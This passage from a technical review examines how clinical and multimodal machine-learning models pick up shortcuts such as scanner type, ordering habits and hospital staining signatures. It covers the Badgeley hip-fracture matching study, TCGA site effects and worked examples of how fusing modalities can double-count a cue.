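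There is much less evidence on note metadata than on images. For departments, a screening analysis by Drenkow and colleagues found that clinical specialty was more strongly associated with the label than race or sex was in two of three tasks on stigmatising language in notes. *TWICE* shows that a model can receive note type as an input, but the timing check does not measure how much note type contributes. Documented cases of a clinical model relying on a note's author or on template wording are hard to find.

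A model could plausibly use note metadata as a shortcut, since a palliative-care doctor's name or a template for suspected sepsis could reveal what staff already believe about the patient. But the convincing image studies changed one thing, such as the ink around a mole, and kept the patient the same. An equivalent test for notes would change the author or template and keep every clinical finding.

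### From one database to another

If models rely on local habits, they should do worse on records from elsewhere, and they usually do. *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (2018) reported performance losses of varying size for models that predict death in hospital.

Rockenschaub and colleagues trained neural networks to predict death, kidney injury and sepsis, using 334,812 intensive-care stays from four databases in the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United States. AUC fell most, by 0.21, when a kidney-injury model trained on the Dutch database was tested on eICU, which covers more than 200 American hospitals.

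The loss can be hidden if the new hospital's patients are easier to classify. A sepsis model trained on eICU had a higher AUC on MIMIC-IV (0.769) than on eICU (0.749), but a model trained on MIMIC-IV reached 0.824 there. Rockenschaub and colleagues therefore recommend training a local model for comparison where there is enough data.

Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, made this comparison with three network designs and three of the same databases. Networks trained elsewhere had AUCs 0.06 to 0.13 lower than networks trained on the local data. The researchers cite differences in patients, clinical practice and measurement. Of 48 repeatedly measured variables, 16 to 18 differed at least moderately between the Swiss database and each American one, compared with 7 between the two American databases.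 Urine output and the oxygen concentration given to patients differed between all three. These differences do not show that the networks used shortcuts, because sicker patients or different units of measurement could also reduce performance.

*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026) more directly separates the effect of ordering habits from that of other inputs. Pike trained models on 7,762 patients from an older part of MIMIC to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The simplest main model relied mostly on the latest measurements. The second added trends and variability, and the third also included when and how often staff took each measurement.

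| Information in the model | AUC in the same hospital, later years | AUC in eICU, 204 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly latest measurements | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Plus trends and variability | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Plus timing and frequency of measurement | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends helped in both places, while timing and frequency helped only in the original hospital. When Pike gave every eICU hospital equal weight, adding timing and frequency made predictions slightly worse. He also cites two other studies from 2026, one in which similar features made models that predict sepsis deaths transfer less well, and another in which they did little to help predict kidney injury.

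Models trained on eICU, however, benefited from timing and frequency both in eICU hospitals held out of training and in MIMIC. The benefit remained when Pike cut the eICU training set to 7,762 patients, so the number of patients does not explain it. He suggests that training on many hospitals teaches a model which habits they share, though he could not rule out other differences between the databases. Rockenschaub and colleagues likewise found that pooling databases reduced the loss to roughly that of the best single source, whereas five training methods designed to improve transfer gave no consistent benefit. In *DISCERN*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report more success from correcting for how each database selects its patients, which raised AUC by 0.036 and 0.035 in transfers between eICU and MIMIC-IV.

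### Clinicians' judgement as information

Agniel and colleagues argue that an order at 4 a.m. reflects the doctor's experience, intuition and examination of the patient, much of which appears nowhere else in the record. A model that ignores the timing of tests loses this information, and they do not recommend discarding it. Pike's eICU results support their argument, since timing remained useful at a new hospital.

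This is a good argument when the habits are stable and the prediction is still useful after doctors have acted. A hospital that wants to forecast its death rate or compare the severity of illness across wards has little reason to exclude its doctors' judgement. An early-warning system, however, needs to work before anyone suspects a problem. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend testing such systems only on predictions made before the first sign of suspicion in the record, and repeating the test with other plausible signs.

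Stability also needs regular checks. Agniel and colleagues say that models using care-process variables need updating, and that one built on their data might be useful only at the two hospitals. In Pike's experiments, randomly removing half of the measurements eliminated the clear benefit of timing and frequency. Retraining on similarly sparse records restored it, but made predictions from complete records worse. Performance can also decline over time within a database, whatever the cause. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, it would miss one more case of sepsis and raise seven more false alarms than its earlier performance implied.

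Developers who want to exclude clinicians' judgement must first separate it from the patient's condition. Badgeley and colleagues point out that this was easy for Agniel's team, because the time of an order and its result were separate variables, whereas an X-ray mixes both kinds of information in the same pixels. Notes also mix the two, since one sentence can contain both a symptom and the doctor's suspicion. Yang and colleagues warn that removing the orders is not enough even in tabular data, because a worried doctor may also have staff measure the patient's blood pressure more often.

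## Hospital studies that combine images with patient and process data

Researchers need images, patient data and visit data for the same people to measure how much of an image model's performance comes from signs of disease and how much from how care was delivered. Badgeley and colleagues assembled such a dataset for hip fractures, and their 2019 study became an early landmark on the question. The study's image network is now dated, so the method used to test it matters more than its exact scores.

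### Hip X-rays at Mount Sinai

The dataset contained 23,602 hip X-rays of 9,024 patients, taken at Mount Sinai between 2008 and 2016. About 3% of the X-rays (779) had a fracture label. For each X-ray, the researchers gathered five patient variables and 14 care-process variables from the image file and the radiologists' dictation database. They trained their models on 17,587 X-rays and tested them on 5,970 X-rays of other patients.

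They began by asking what a film reveals. They passed each one through a network trained on everyday photographs, then fitted simple models to its output to predict 20 things: the fracture, the five patient variables and the 14 process variables. All 20 predictions beat chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. For the fracture it was 0.78. (The researchers kept only the two most common values of variables such as the scanner, so the perfect score means telling two machines apart, not all twelve.)

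An order's priority is not visible in the image, so the model presumably inferred it from things that tend to accompany urgency, such as the machine used or the patient's age. Of the 19 variables other than fracture, 15 were associated with fracture across the whole collection, so a model could use many indirect cues to predict fracture correctly.

Badgeley and colleagues then compared models with different inputs, using only facts known when the technician took the film. The image alone gave an AUC of 0.78 and the patient variables 0.79. The process variables alone gave 0.89, and adding the image made no difference. The best model used all three and reached 0.91.

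AUC is a blunt measure when only 3% of films have a fracture, so that comparison may understate what the image added. The area under the precision-recall curve depends more on how many of the highest-ranked films have a fracture. In the preprint by Badgeley and colleagues, that area was 0.14 for patient and process variables together and 0.40 with the image added. The image therefore contained information that the recorded variables lacked, which may have been signs of the fracture or unrecorded facts about the patient and the visit.

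### Fracture patients and their doubles

A model that scores 0.78 from the film might detect broken bone, or it might recognise the kind of patient and visit that go with a fracture. To separate the two, Badgeley and colleagues used the same model but changed the test patients. They kept the 207 fracture films and chose a similar number of films without a fracture, first at random and then from patients who resembled the fracture patients more and more closely, to form matched test sets. In a matched set, an 80-year-old woman with a broken hip, a recent fall and an urgent order would have a counterpart much like her whose hip was intact.

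| Variables on which the two groups matched | AUC | Fracture films flagged | Other films wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.77 | 75% | 23% |
| Age and sex | 0.76 | 78% | 34% |
| All patient variables | 0.67 | 75% | 45% |
| Patient and process variables | 0.52 | 74% | 63% |

With everything matched, the 95% interval for the AUC ran from 0.46 to 0.58, which is consistent with guessing. According to the error rates in the preprint, the model flagged about three-quarters of the fractures in every set, but its false alarms nearly tripled. It gave high scores to people whose age, symptoms and care resembled those of fracture patients, whether or not they had a fracture.

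Matching on age and sex barely changed the AUC. Large public image collections tend to include those variables, so a developer who balanced only demographics would have passed this model. The fall to 0.67 is harder to interpret because matching on symptoms also happened to even out the fracture rates on the two main scanners, so the drop may be due as much to the scanners as to the patients. The 411 films in the last set also came from only 186 people, so the interval is probably a little too narrow.

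Badgeley and colleagues ran this test on the image-only model, not the fused one that reached 0.91. In a fully matched set, the patient and process variables would no longer help the fused model, so its AUC would probably have dropped substantially too, though perhaps not to 0.52. Inferring the order priority from the film helps a model less when it receives the priority directly, so training might have put more weight on film features specific to fractures. Running the fused model on the same 411 films would have shown how far its AUC dropped.

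### The model that held up

William Gale, one of Badgeley's co-authors, had already led the development of a hip-fracture model in Adelaide with an AUC of 0.99. The team applied the same matching to that model's test results, and its AUC was 0.99 on both a random selection and the fully matched one. A model can therefore still detect hip fractures accurately when the test cases are matched.

The Adelaide test was easier in one respect, because the researchers had fewer variables to match on and those variables were less strongly associated with fracture. Still, an AUC of 0.99 leaves little room for a model that depends on them. Badgeley and colleagues propose several reasons for the difference:

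- **Cropping.** Gale's team first trained a network to find the hip joint and cut out the rest of the film. This removes any markers at the edges, though probably not every trace of the scanner.
- **Resolution.** The Adelaide model received the joint at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The Mount Sinai model received the whole film at 299 by 299, and a thin fracture line may not survive that reduction.
- **Number of fractures.** The Mount Sinai training set had 572. Adelaide had about twice as many training films and a fracture rate of 12%, which implies roughly seven times as many fractures. Badgeley and colleagues also cite a study of enlarged hearts in which performance levelled off at 200 positive examples, but an enlarged heart takes up far more of a film than a crack in a bone.
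- **Source of the data.** The Adelaide films all came from emergency patients. Mount Sinai's also came from wards and outpatient clinics, so the department and its scanner could reveal more about who was likely to have a fracture. The Adelaide labels were also partly manual, whereas Mount Sinai's came from software.

The two models differed in all these ways at once, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. Cropping and resolution are the most useful candidates to test, because a developer can change them without collecting data from new patients. Training one network on cropped and uncropped versions of the Mount Sinai films would have been a good first check.

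### Adding the score to what the doctor knows

A radiologist who receives a fracture score also knows the patient's age, symptoms and location in the hospital. If the score already reflects those facts, the radiologist may count them twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a clinician doing this by using naive Bayes to combine the image model's score with the patient and process variables. Naive Bayes multiplies the likelihood ratios of pieces of evidence as though they were independent.

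With the image score and all the variables, the simulated clinician reached an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the jointly trained model. With only the image score and the patient variables, the clinician reached 0.84, compared with 0.86 for the corresponding joint model. Both differences were small but statistically significant, and in both cases the clinician did better with the score than without it. With all the variables, the gap was wider on the precision-recall measure, where the clinician scored 0.33 and the joint model 0.40.

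These numbers could still miss serious harm, because AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. It does not measure calibration, which requires that about 40% of the patients given a 40% risk have the disease. Suppose that 3% of patients have a fracture and that an urgent order has a likelihood ratio of 5. The correct estimate for a patient with an urgent order is about 13%. If the image score only repeats the urgency of the order and the clinician multiplies by 5 again, the estimate becomes 44%. Repeating this error for every patient exaggerates the risks but leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. A hospital that sends patients for an MRI scan above some fixed risk would send far too many.

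The experiment measured ranking and errors at a chosen threshold, so the size of any such harm at Mount Sinai is unknown. The simulation is also only a rough model of a doctor, because real radiologists may discount a score that seems to repeat what they know, or may trust it too much. Naive Bayes also treats the patient and process variables as independent of one another, so some of its shortfall may be unrelated to the image.

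Badgeley and colleagues argue that a system working entirely on its own can benefit from patient and process variables whether or not anyone knows it uses them. But if a system advises a radiologist, the radiologist has to know how much of the score is new evidence. They favour models that take these variables as explicit inputs, because such models can report how much each variable contributed.

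### How far the hip result reaches

The researchers used an image network trained on photographs and did not retrain its main layers on X-rays. They compressed the network's 2,048 output numbers for each film into the ten combinations that varied most between films. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten. A fracture changes a small part of the picture, so this procedure could easily have discarded information about the fracture while keeping information about the scanner.

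The study therefore shows that a model can reach an AUC of 0.78 with almost no ability to detect the fracture itself. It is weak evidence about what a network trained fully on the same films would do. The researchers made these simplifications so they could compare many models quickly instead of building the best one.

The labels and variables also had faults. Software inferred fractures from the radiologists' reports, counting a fracture anywhere in the image as positive and a report that didn't mention one as negative. A report could cover several films, and the fracture may not have been visible on each. Patients with fractures were less likely to have pain recorded, which is surprising because hip fractures are usually painful. The software searched for pain in the doctor's stated reason for the X-ray, and a doctor who writes "fall" may not add "pain", so this patient variable may partly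 reflect how doctors fill in forms.

About 8,000 films had no recorded department, and the researchers coded missing categories like this one as a separate value. Some of the 0.89 for process data may therefore come from which fields staff left blank, the same kind of cue as a missing blood test.

### Slides and genes from the same hospitals

Cancer researchers now often combine microscope images of tumour tissue with genetic data from the same tumour. Most use The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public American collection of data from more than 11,000 patients with 33 types of cancer. Many hospitals supplied the tissue, and each preserved, stained and scanned it in its own way.

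Networks can easily learn to tell which hospital a slide came from. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained networks to do this and reached average AUCs of 0.964 to 0.998 in six cancers. A model that used the patients' clinical characteristics instead averaged 0.623, so differences between the patients explain little of this. Standardising the colours lowered the AUCs only modestly, and the average stayed above 0.85 with every method. In *Biased data, biased AI*, even a network trained only on non-medical pictures identified the right hospital, from more than 140, for 70% of slides.

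To see whether other predictions relied on this signature, Howard and colleagues compared two ways of splitting the data into training and test sets. The usual way allows slides from one hospital to appear in both sets. The alternative, which they call preserved-site cross-validation, keeps all of a hospital's slides in the same set, so the network is tested only on hospitals that were not in its training data. An optimisation step keeps the mix of outcomes as similar as possible across the sets.

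Networks could predict 56 features under the usual division. Under the stricter one, 51 of these had a lower AUC, and 20 were no longer detectable. Predictions of features that pathologists can see, such as tumour grade, mostly held up, but some predictions of genetic mutations and patient outcomes did not. For squamous lung cancer, the AUC for predicting progression within three years fell from 0.589 to 0.485. The hospital's signature distorted some results badly and many only slightly, with an average AUC loss of 0.069 across all features.

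Differences between hospitals' patients can also cause this kind of loss, as can having few test cases because a mutation is rare. But when Howard and colleagues added an artificial stain to slides from a single hospital, it overwhelmed a real biological difference between the groups. This supports their view that staining is a main cause.

The genetic data also carry traces of the hospital, called batch effects, which come from how and where staff processed the samples. *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications* notes that patient outcomes and genomic features also vary with the hospital that supplied the tissue. The hospital can therefore affect both the slide and the genetic data while also predicting survival. This gives the two modalities a common cause, as with the bedside X-ray and its note.

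*Pan-Cancer Integrative Histology-Genomic Analysis via Interpretable Multimodal Deep Learning* (2021) combined slides and genetic data in 14 cancers from this collection to predict survival more accurately. In *Multimodal deep learning* (2023), a letter about that work, Howard, Jakob Kather and Alexander Pearson asked whether the improvement was real or due to batch effects.

Most later research cannot answer these questions. *Machine learning-based multimodal prognostic models integrating pathology images and high-throughput omic data* (Jennings, Broad and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 48 studies that predicted survival from slides and molecular data. All 48 used TCGA, only five tested the combined model on outside data, and only one described steps against batch effects in both modalities. Of the 34 studies that compared the combined model with a single-modality one, 33 found the combined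 model better, though often by little. Only four studies checked calibration, so nearly all of them would miss the problem that AUC could hide in the hip study.

*Multimodal Cancer Modeling in the Age of Foundation Model Embeddings* (Song, Borjigin-Wang et al., 2025) used late fusion to combine slides, gene activity and written pathology reports for 7,982 TCGA patients. It measured performance by the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one who died sooner had the higher predicted risk. Models using a single modality scored about 0.75, and the model combining all three scored 0.788. But a model given only the cancer type and the patient's age, sex, race and ethnicity scored 0.747.

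Fusion also helped within most of the common cancers. In breast cancer, for instance, it raised the C-index from 0.648 for the best single modality to 0.720. Recognising the type of cancer cannot explain these gains, but recognising the hospital still might, because Song and colleagues balanced their test groups by demographics, cancer type and deaths, which allows patients from the same hospital to appear in both the training and test data.

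A gain is more credible when it holds on outside data. Yavuz, Kahya and colleagues (2026) report in *MIST* that their method of combining slides and genes beat standard fusion methods on four external groups of patients, with colon, kidney, lung and brain cancers. A signature specific to one TCGA hospital should be of little use in those groups. A second modality does not always help, however. Hu, Tripodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* that fusion helped mainly when neither modality dominated, based on two commercial collections. When they predicted the number of mutations in lung tumours, a model using gene activity alone was clearly more accurate than two of the three fused models.

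Agreement between a tumour's slide and its gene activity may not mean that both reflect the same biology. Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues (2026) tested this inference on 8,979 TCGA patients in *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* They trained models to bring each slide's representation close to that of the same tumour's gene activity, much as ConVIRT does with X-rays and reports. They then applied a diagnostic procedure to prediction tasks whose signal they had deliberately confounded. With this type of model, the procedure wrongly classed the signal as shared biology in 92% of cases. In simulations, such errors became more common with more patients and stronger signals. The procedure made far fewer of these errors with models that kept shared and modality-specific information separate, though its results for them were often inconclusive.

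Steiner and colleagues also measured how much of a slide model's performance came from differences between groups of patients. The AUC for predicting a high number of mutations fell by 0.24 when they compared only patients with the same type of cancer, and by 0.19 to 0.24, depending on the model, when they compared only patients from the same hospital. These drops overlap because different hospitals contributed different cancers, and the data are not enough to fully separate them.

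Separating training and test data by hospital does not remove confounders that lie in the tumour. Dawood, Branson and colleagues showed in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (2026) that biomarkers often occur together, so a model trained to detect one may learn signs of another. Its accuracy then varies with whether the other biomarker is present. That pattern could recur in every hospital, and adding genetic data would help only if the data measured the target biomarker directly.

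### Race in images and notes

The hospital's signature can also reveal patients' ancestry. Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict genetic ancestry from breast cancer slides. The AUC was 0.798 when they split the data the usual way, but 0.507 when they kept each hospital's slides entirely in either the training or the test set. The networks had apparently recognised the hospital and predicted the ancestry most common among its patients. The University of Chicago was the only hospital in the collection where most breast cancer patients had African ancestry. There, networks trained the usual way assigned African ancestry to patients of European ancestry more often than networks trained with hospitals kept separate. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it came from only three patients of European ancestry.

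Gichoya and colleagues (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, even at hospitals that had supplied no training data. A signature specific to the training hospitals would not transfer to new ones, so the signal in X-rays appears to be something else. Body mass index and the mix of diseases did not explain the result either.

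In *Write It Like You See It* (2022), Adam and colleagues removed explicit mentions of race from clinical notes and found that models could still predict patients' race, although human experts could not do so accurately. In a simulation, models trained on the redacted notes reproduced existing biases in treatment.

A developer who deletes race from the patient table may therefore leave it in both the image and the clinical note. This makes race a plausible cross-modal cue, but these results mostly concern whether race can be detected. Whether a fused model uses race to predict a disease also depends on how useful race is for that prediction in the hospital's data. To test this, researchers would have to vary the link between race and the label, as Bender's team did with its two machines, rather than only measure race in each modality separately.

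### Chest X-rays with records, and products in use

*MedFuse* (Hayat, Geras and Shamout, 2022) combines chest X-rays with repeated measurements from MIMIC's intensive-care records to predict death in hospital and a range of conditions. Many patients had no X-ray, so the model is designed to work with or without one. This is practical, but whether a patient has an X-ray is itself a care-process variable. If adding X-rays raises the AUC, the gain could come from the appearance of the lungs, from image features that reveal a bedside machine, or from the fact that a clinician ordered an X-ray. Matching patients on the type of machine and the reason for the order, as in the hip study, would help separate these explanations.

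All the combined models described here are research models, so they give no direct evidence about products in hospitals. Jennings and colleagues judged the slide-and-gene models far from ready for clinical evaluation, and noted that most of them need RNA sequencing, which Britain's health service does not routinely do.

Badgeley and colleagues discuss one commercial product, a fracture detector called OsteoDetect, which uses images alone. According to a letter from the US Food and Drug Administration, it raised the AUC of the people reading the films from 0.84 to 0.89. Badgeley and colleagues infer from its description that its developers trained it to mark the fracture pixel by pixel, which should make it harder for a model to rely on the scanner or the imaging order. Finding out which cues OsteoDetect uses would require testing it on matched patients, because readers' accuracy can improve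 whichever cues it uses.

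## Theory: when combining modalities multiplies a cue and when it dilutes it

A second modality can strengthen a shortcut by repeating its cue or weaken it by adding evidence of the disease, and many clinical notes do both. We can calculate each effect separately in a hypothetical example, again with a bedside X-ray machine.

### One machine, two readings

Suppose a hospital uses its bedside machine for 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of patients without it. A bedside film then has a likelihood ratio for pneumonia of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A model can only infer which machine took the film, using the film's geometry and words in the note. Suppose also that each inference is right for 80% of patients, whichever machine took the film, and that the two inferences make their errors independently.

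A patient with pneumonia can get a positive reading in two ways. The film came from the bedside machine and the reading is right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), or it came from a standard machine and the reading is wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). The total probability is 0.68. For a patient without pneumonia, it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. One positive reading therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.68 / 0.32 = 2.125, which is less than 4 because the reading is sometimes wrong.

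The probability of two positive readings is 0.8 × 0.8² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.52 in patients with pneumonia and 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16 in patients without it. Their combined ratio is 0.52 / 0.16 = 3.25. The note only makes it more certain that the film came from the bedside machine.

A model that treats the readings as independent evidence of pneumonia will instead multiply 2.125 by 2.125 and get 4.52. That is higher than the ratio for knowing the machine with certainty, but readings that are informative only about the machine can't be stronger evidence than knowing the machine itself. The simulated clinician in the hip-fracture study multiplied ratios in the same way.

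If 10% of patients have pneumonia, the odds before any evidence are 1 to 9. The new odds are these odds times the likelihood ratio, and the risk is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds. One positive reading has a likelihood ratio of 2.125, so the new odds are 2.125 / 9 = 0.236 and the risk is 0.236 / 1.236, or 19%.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
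| One positive reading | 2.125 | 0.236 | 19% |
| Two positive readings, combined correctly | 3.25 | 0.361 | 27% |
| Bedside machine known for certain | 4 | 0.444 | 31% |
| Two positive readings, multiplied as if independent | 4.52 | 0.502 | 33% |

The error grows with each additional reading of the machine. If the order record supplies a third reading of the same quality, the correct risk is 30%, but multiplying gives 52%. The correct ratio cannot exceed 4, however many readings agree, while the multiplied ratio has no upper limit.

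Medical statisticians know this problem from combining diagnostic tests. Two tests are conditionally independent if, among patients with the same disease status, knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the other. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows that repeating even a weak test eventually gives an accurate diagnosis, but only if the repetitions are conditionally independent. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* argues that this assumption is reasonable only when the tests have different biological bases, and describes a correction that adds a covariance term to the product of the two sensitivities. In the pneumonia example, adding the covariance of 0.058 to the product, 0.68² = 0.462, gives the correct 0.52. The correlation between the readings is only 0.26, so even a weak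 dependence can push the multiplied ratio past its logical limit.

Real tests can depart from independence by more than chance would explain. In *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis*, 69 patients were positive on all five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, while a model that assumed conditional independence predicted 49.

Late fusion does not have to make this mistake. Averaging the two predicted risks of 19% gives 19%, which is too low. *Honey authenticity*, a paper on forensic reporting in food testing, suggests a similarly cautious rule of counting only one finding when several may be strongly correlated. A late-fusion rule that fits its weights to patients with both inputs can learn to discount each reading, and in this example it would give exactly 3.25. A jointly trained model could do the same with enough data.

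Even a model that combines the readings correctly still depends on how the hospital chooses which patients get a bedside film. Suppose the model moves to a hospital where every patient gets one and 10% again have pneumonia. The type of machine is now unrelated to pneumonia, so the average predicted risk should be 10%. It would be 16% with one reading and 20% with two correctly combined readings. Multiplying the readings would give 25%. Adding the note therefore makes the overestimate worse even when the model combines the readings correctly.

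At the original hospital, the second reading would look like an improvement because it raises the AUC from 0.68 to 0.74. Developers who see such a gain after adding a modality cannot tell from the AUC alone whether the model has learned more about the disease or become better at recognising the machine.

### Genuine evidence and the cue's share

Suppose the note also records a fever and a raised white-cell count, which together have a likelihood ratio of *G*. For simplicity, assume these findings are unrelated to the machine among patients with the same disease status. Their ratio then multiplies the cue's, so the logarithms add. The cue's share of the total log evidence is ln 3.25 / (ln 3.25 + ln *G*). With *G* = 5, this is 1.18 / (1.18 + 1.61), or 42%.

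| Likelihood ratio of the genuine evidence | Cue's share of the log evidence | Risk without the cue | Risk with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 100% | 10% | 27% |
| 2 | 63% | 18% | 42% |
| 5 | 42% | 36% | 64% |
| 20 | 28% | 69% | 88% |
| 100 | 20% | 92% | 97% |

The cue's share falls steadily, which is dilution, but the cue still multiplies the odds by 3.25 in every row. It also changes the estimated risk more at a ratio of 5 than with no genuine evidence. A falling share is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the cue can do.

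The harm depends on which decisions change. If doctors treat patients whose risk is above 25%, a patient needs genuine evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 3 without the cue, but only 0.92 with it. Patients between those values receive treatment because of the machine, while a patient with a ratio of 20 would have received it anyway. The cue can also cancel evidence against the disease. If a normal temperature and white-cell count have a ratio of 0.3, the risk should drop to 3%, but two positive readings of the machine bring it back to 10%.

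A small average share can hide this problem. If most test patients have clear symptoms, the cue will rarely decide the prediction, and removing it will barely change the AUC. The patients the cue does affect have ambiguous findings, and doctors need the most help with those patients.

The film usually contains some genuine evidence too, which makes dilution harder to achieve. Suppose signs in the lungs have a ratio of 5. In the film alone, the cue's share is then 0.75 / (0.75 + 1.61), or 32%. A note that only repeats the cue raises the share to 42%. To bring it back below 32%, the note must also supply genuine evidence with a ratio above about 2.5. Combining modalities thus dilutes the cue only when the new modality adds enough about the disease to outweigh what it repeats about the machine. (In practice, fever and bedside films may both be more common in the sickest patients, so multiplying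 their ratios would double count the severity of illness as well.)

Fusion can also supply evidence that neither modality contains alone. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two measurements that each have the same distribution in both disease states. In one state their correlation is +0.8, so they tend to fall on the same side of their averages. In the other it is −0.8, so they tend to fall on opposite sides. Either measurement alone leaves the diagnosis at 50–50, but a rule that checks whether they fall on the same side is wrong only 20.5% of the time. Late fusion, which combines a prediction from each measurement, would miss this evidence because both predictions are always 50%.

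### What training settles on

Genuine evidence can dilute a cue only if the model learns to use it. Researchers had noticed that a network trained on several modalities sometimes does worse than the best network trained on just one of them. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved that this can happen in a simplified setting. Their network has a one-layer encoder for each of two modalities, adds the encoders' outputs and trains both encoders at once. (They call this late fusion, but it is joint fusion as defined here.) Each modality alone is enough to identify the right class in most cases, but is too weak in a small share.

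Training starts from random weights, so one encoder happens to match its modality's signal slightly better than the other. The better an encoder matches the signal, the faster it improves, so this small lead grows quickly. Once the leading encoder fits the training data, little error remains to drive learning, and the other encoder stays close to its random starting point. The network then makes no errors on its training data, but it has learned each class from only one modality.

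On new cases, the network's error rate is approximately the average of the two single-modality networks' error rates, weighted by each modality's chance of winning this competition. For example, if the film alone gives an error rate of 2%, the note alone gives 6%, and the film wins 70% of the time, the combined network's error rate is about 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 6% = 3.2%, which is worse than using the film alone. Training tends to settle on the modality with the stronger signal, but the weaker one can still win because the network's starting weights are random.

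Experiments on other tasks show similar behaviour. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) trained a network on sound and video and found that its visual part stayed below 48% accuracy, compared with 53.4% when trained alone. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) gave networks two identical copies of the same input, and many still relied on one copy and ignored the other. A strong preference for one modality therefore doesn't prove that it contains more information. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) adds that a network can first learn the modality that reduces its errors less.

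Vision-language models can become imbalanced toward text before they receive any medical data, because developers often train them on text first. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) found that the longer this text-only phase lasted, the less attention the model later gave to images.

This competition favours the modality with the more obvious cue, because a scanner's signature or a phrase such as "suspected glaucoma" is often easier to learn than a faint sign of disease. When both modalities contain the cue, it matters little which one the network learns from, since it can recognise the bedside machine from either the film or the note. Blanking the other input would then change little, which is one reason such a test can miss a shared cue.

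Developers have tried to restore the balance by slowing the learning of the dominant modality. According to *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026), theoretical work has shown that an early phase of learning from one modality can leave a lasting bias, which these adjustments alone cannot fully correct. *UniMod* instead requires the model to predict the diagnosis from the image alone, from the text alone, and from both together. On its glaucoma data, this gave an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.849 for adjusting learning speeds.

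That remedy makes an image encoder learn something predictive, but the encoder can meet that requirement by detecting the scanner. *UniMod* also trains each patient's image and text representations to be similar, which could preserve a cue that both contain. For fluid around the lungs, the text alone reached an AUC of about 0.964 and the full model 0.966, which shows how little a combined score can depend on the image. The text was the radiologist's report, which may simply state the finding.

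More generally, common training objectives reward predictive information of any kind. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a review of multimodal learning, describes sarcasm-detection models that relied on canned laughter. It notes that genuine links between modalities and statistical shortcuts both increase the same measure of mutual information, so a model that only maximises this measure cannot distinguish them.

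### What the theorems guarantee

*What Makes Multi-modal Learning Better than Single (Provably)* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2021) gives a more favourable result than the competition theorem, which some of the same researchers proved later. It considers models that first turn the inputs into a representation and then predict the answer from it. The paper defines a representation's quality by how much more error the best possible predictor would make with it than with the true representation. Its theorem bounds the difference in error between a model with more modalities and one with fewer by the difference in representation quality, plus terms that shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of training examples.

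The argument for adding modalities is that a model can ignore an extra input, so with ideal training it can fit the training data at least as well as a model without that input. But an extra input also enlarges the set of possible models, and choosing reliably from a larger set takes more data. Another modality should help when the improvement in fit outweighs the loss of reliability.

Huang and colleagues tested this on recordings of actors expressing emotions. With all 13,200 training examples, a model using text alone identified 49.9% of the emotions, and one using text, video and audio identified 53.9%. With a thousandth of the examples, the model using all three modalities identified only 32.2%, while a model using just two of them identified 38.4%.

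The theorem assumes that training finds the best available model, which modality competition can prevent. Huang and colleagues proved only for a special linear case that the larger set of modalities gives a representation at least as good as the smaller set, and they left the general case open. *Quantifying Multimodal Capabilities* (2026) gives a related proof for a different type of model, but states the advantage "in terms of fitting the training data".

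Lu (2023), in *A Theory of Multimodal Learning*, explains how training on two modalities can help even if only one is available later. In Lu's example, the first modality is a number *x*, the second is *y* = *θx* for some unknown constant *θ*, and the label is sin(1/*y*). Dividing *y* by *x* in a single example gives *θ*, and the label can then be predicted from *x* alone. Without *y*, many values of *θ* may fit the observed labels, because the sine curve oscillates rapidly.

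Lu calls the two requirements connection (a model can learn to infer one modality from the other) and heterogeneity (the task is easier with both modalities than with one). When both hold, the theoretical limit on the model's extra error can be smaller by a factor of up to √*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples. If the two modalities are identical, the connection is perfect but the second modality adds nothing.

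Neither Huang's theorem nor Lu's covers a move to a new hospital, because both apply only to error on cases from the same distribution as the training data. They can show that a model with two modalities has a lower average error on patients at the original hospital, but they place no limit on its error on a different distribution of patients. In Lu's example, predictions from *x* would be wrong at a new hospital with a different *θ*, although the relation between *y* and the label would be unchanged.

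In the bedside machine example, the advantage can even reverse. On *P*, where sick patients are more likely to get the machine, the second reading raises the AUC from 0.68 to 0.74. On *Q*, a hospital where 20% of sick and 80% of healthy patients get a bedside film, the same reading lowers the AUC from 0.32 to 0.26. Both changes occur because the extra modality identifies the machine more reliably.

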